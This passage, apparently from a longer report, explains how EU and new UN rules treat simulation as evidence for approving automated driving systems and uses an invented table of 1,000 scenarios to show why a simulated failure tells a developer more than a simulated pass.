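*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) allows simulation as part of the evidence for approving fully automated vehicles, but not as the only evidence. The approval authority must also carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

A manufacturer that uses simulation has to show that the simulation is credible. The credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the ADS and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The manufacturer must document its assumptions, the data it used for calibration and validation, and the sources of uncertainty. It must also justify how much difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test. For models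 with random elements, it has to state how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. The assessment then defines the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulation as evidence.

Manufacturers must also trace results to the simulator version that produced them, because an update to the simulator, the sensors or the driving software can undo agreement measured earlier between simulated and road results. Lambertenghi and colleagues also raise this problem in their survey.

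The regulation covers the roads and actors as well as the simulator. Physical tests must include T-junctions, crossroads, roundabouts and obstacles on a curve where these are part of the vehicle's intended operating conditions. They must also include cut-ins at different distances and speeds, and a vehicle ahead whose speed varies realistically. In simulation, the credibility requirements apply to the whole set of tools, including any traffic model that moves the actors.

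A list of required situations ensures that the tests are varied, but not that the situations appear in realistic proportions. The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. To show by simulation that the risk isn't higher, a manufacturer would also need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads. These provisions are from the 2022 text. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current version dates from March 2026.

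In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), is for countries where an authority approves vehicle types before sale. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires manufacturers to test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, to monitor their vehicles after launch, and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the ADS is safe.

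The UN texts leave more to the manufacturer's argument than the EU's list of tests does. In a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the working group's co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Under a proposed explanation of the rules, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can use the manufacturer's claims and the intended operating conditions to choose scenarios, including roads and actors, for confirmatory tests. If a manufacturer claims that its ADS turns left safely at narrow junctions, an assessor can choose a narrow junction for the test. These tests can be virtual if they stay within the simulation tools' capabilities.

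Regulators are still working out how much evidence will satisfy an assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) contains draft evidence guidance that the working party expected to refine for its September session. A successor group plans to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes safety cases and the comparison with a competent and careful driver.

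Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports that the United States is among the markets that endorsed the new rules. The endorsement doesn't make them American law. In January 2026 the US representative said the country intended to publish the draft Global Technical Regulation for public comment.

### Reading a failure and reading a pass

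Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios in simulation and could somehow find out how each would end on the road. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| | Would fail on the road | Would pass on the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Passes in simulation | 5 | 931 | 936 |

A developer can do much more with a simulated failure than with a pass, even though three quarters of the failures are false alarms and 99.5% of the passes are correct, because a failure provides a particular crash to examine. The developer can check whether a replayed car drove into the ego vehicle, whether the images were trustworthy, and whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. The remaining cases can go to a test track. With 64 failures, this work is manageable, and it reveals 15 real faults.

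The other five are among the 936 passes, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If the developer staged the passes on a track in random order, finding the first of the five would take about 156 tests on average. Leaving the passes unchecked is also risky, because one in 187 is wrong, which is far too many for a developer who needs to show a failure rate below one in 10,000.

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that an ADS handles tight left turns safely, but a pass shows only that the tested version of the software got through one concrete scenario, with one set of actors and one model of the car. To support the general claim, the pass would have to hold for the real car, for slightly different speeds and distances, and for situations nobody has tried.

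A simulated failure may be real even if it doesn't reappear on the track. The modular program on the model car failed in half of its real runs on the hard layout. At that rate, two track tests would both succeed a quarter of the time, and a developer who stopped there would dismiss a real fault.

Developers can learn more from a pass by checking how narrowly the ego vehicle succeeded. In the example with the hedge, the simulated car stopped 6.5 metres before the pedestrian, but the three plausible simulator errors totalled 7.1 metres. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest in their survey that a verdict may have to remain unresolved when such errors could change it. The developer would then test this bend on a track before one where the car stopped with 20 metres to spare. The three errors together would not change the result on that second bend, though an unidentified error might.
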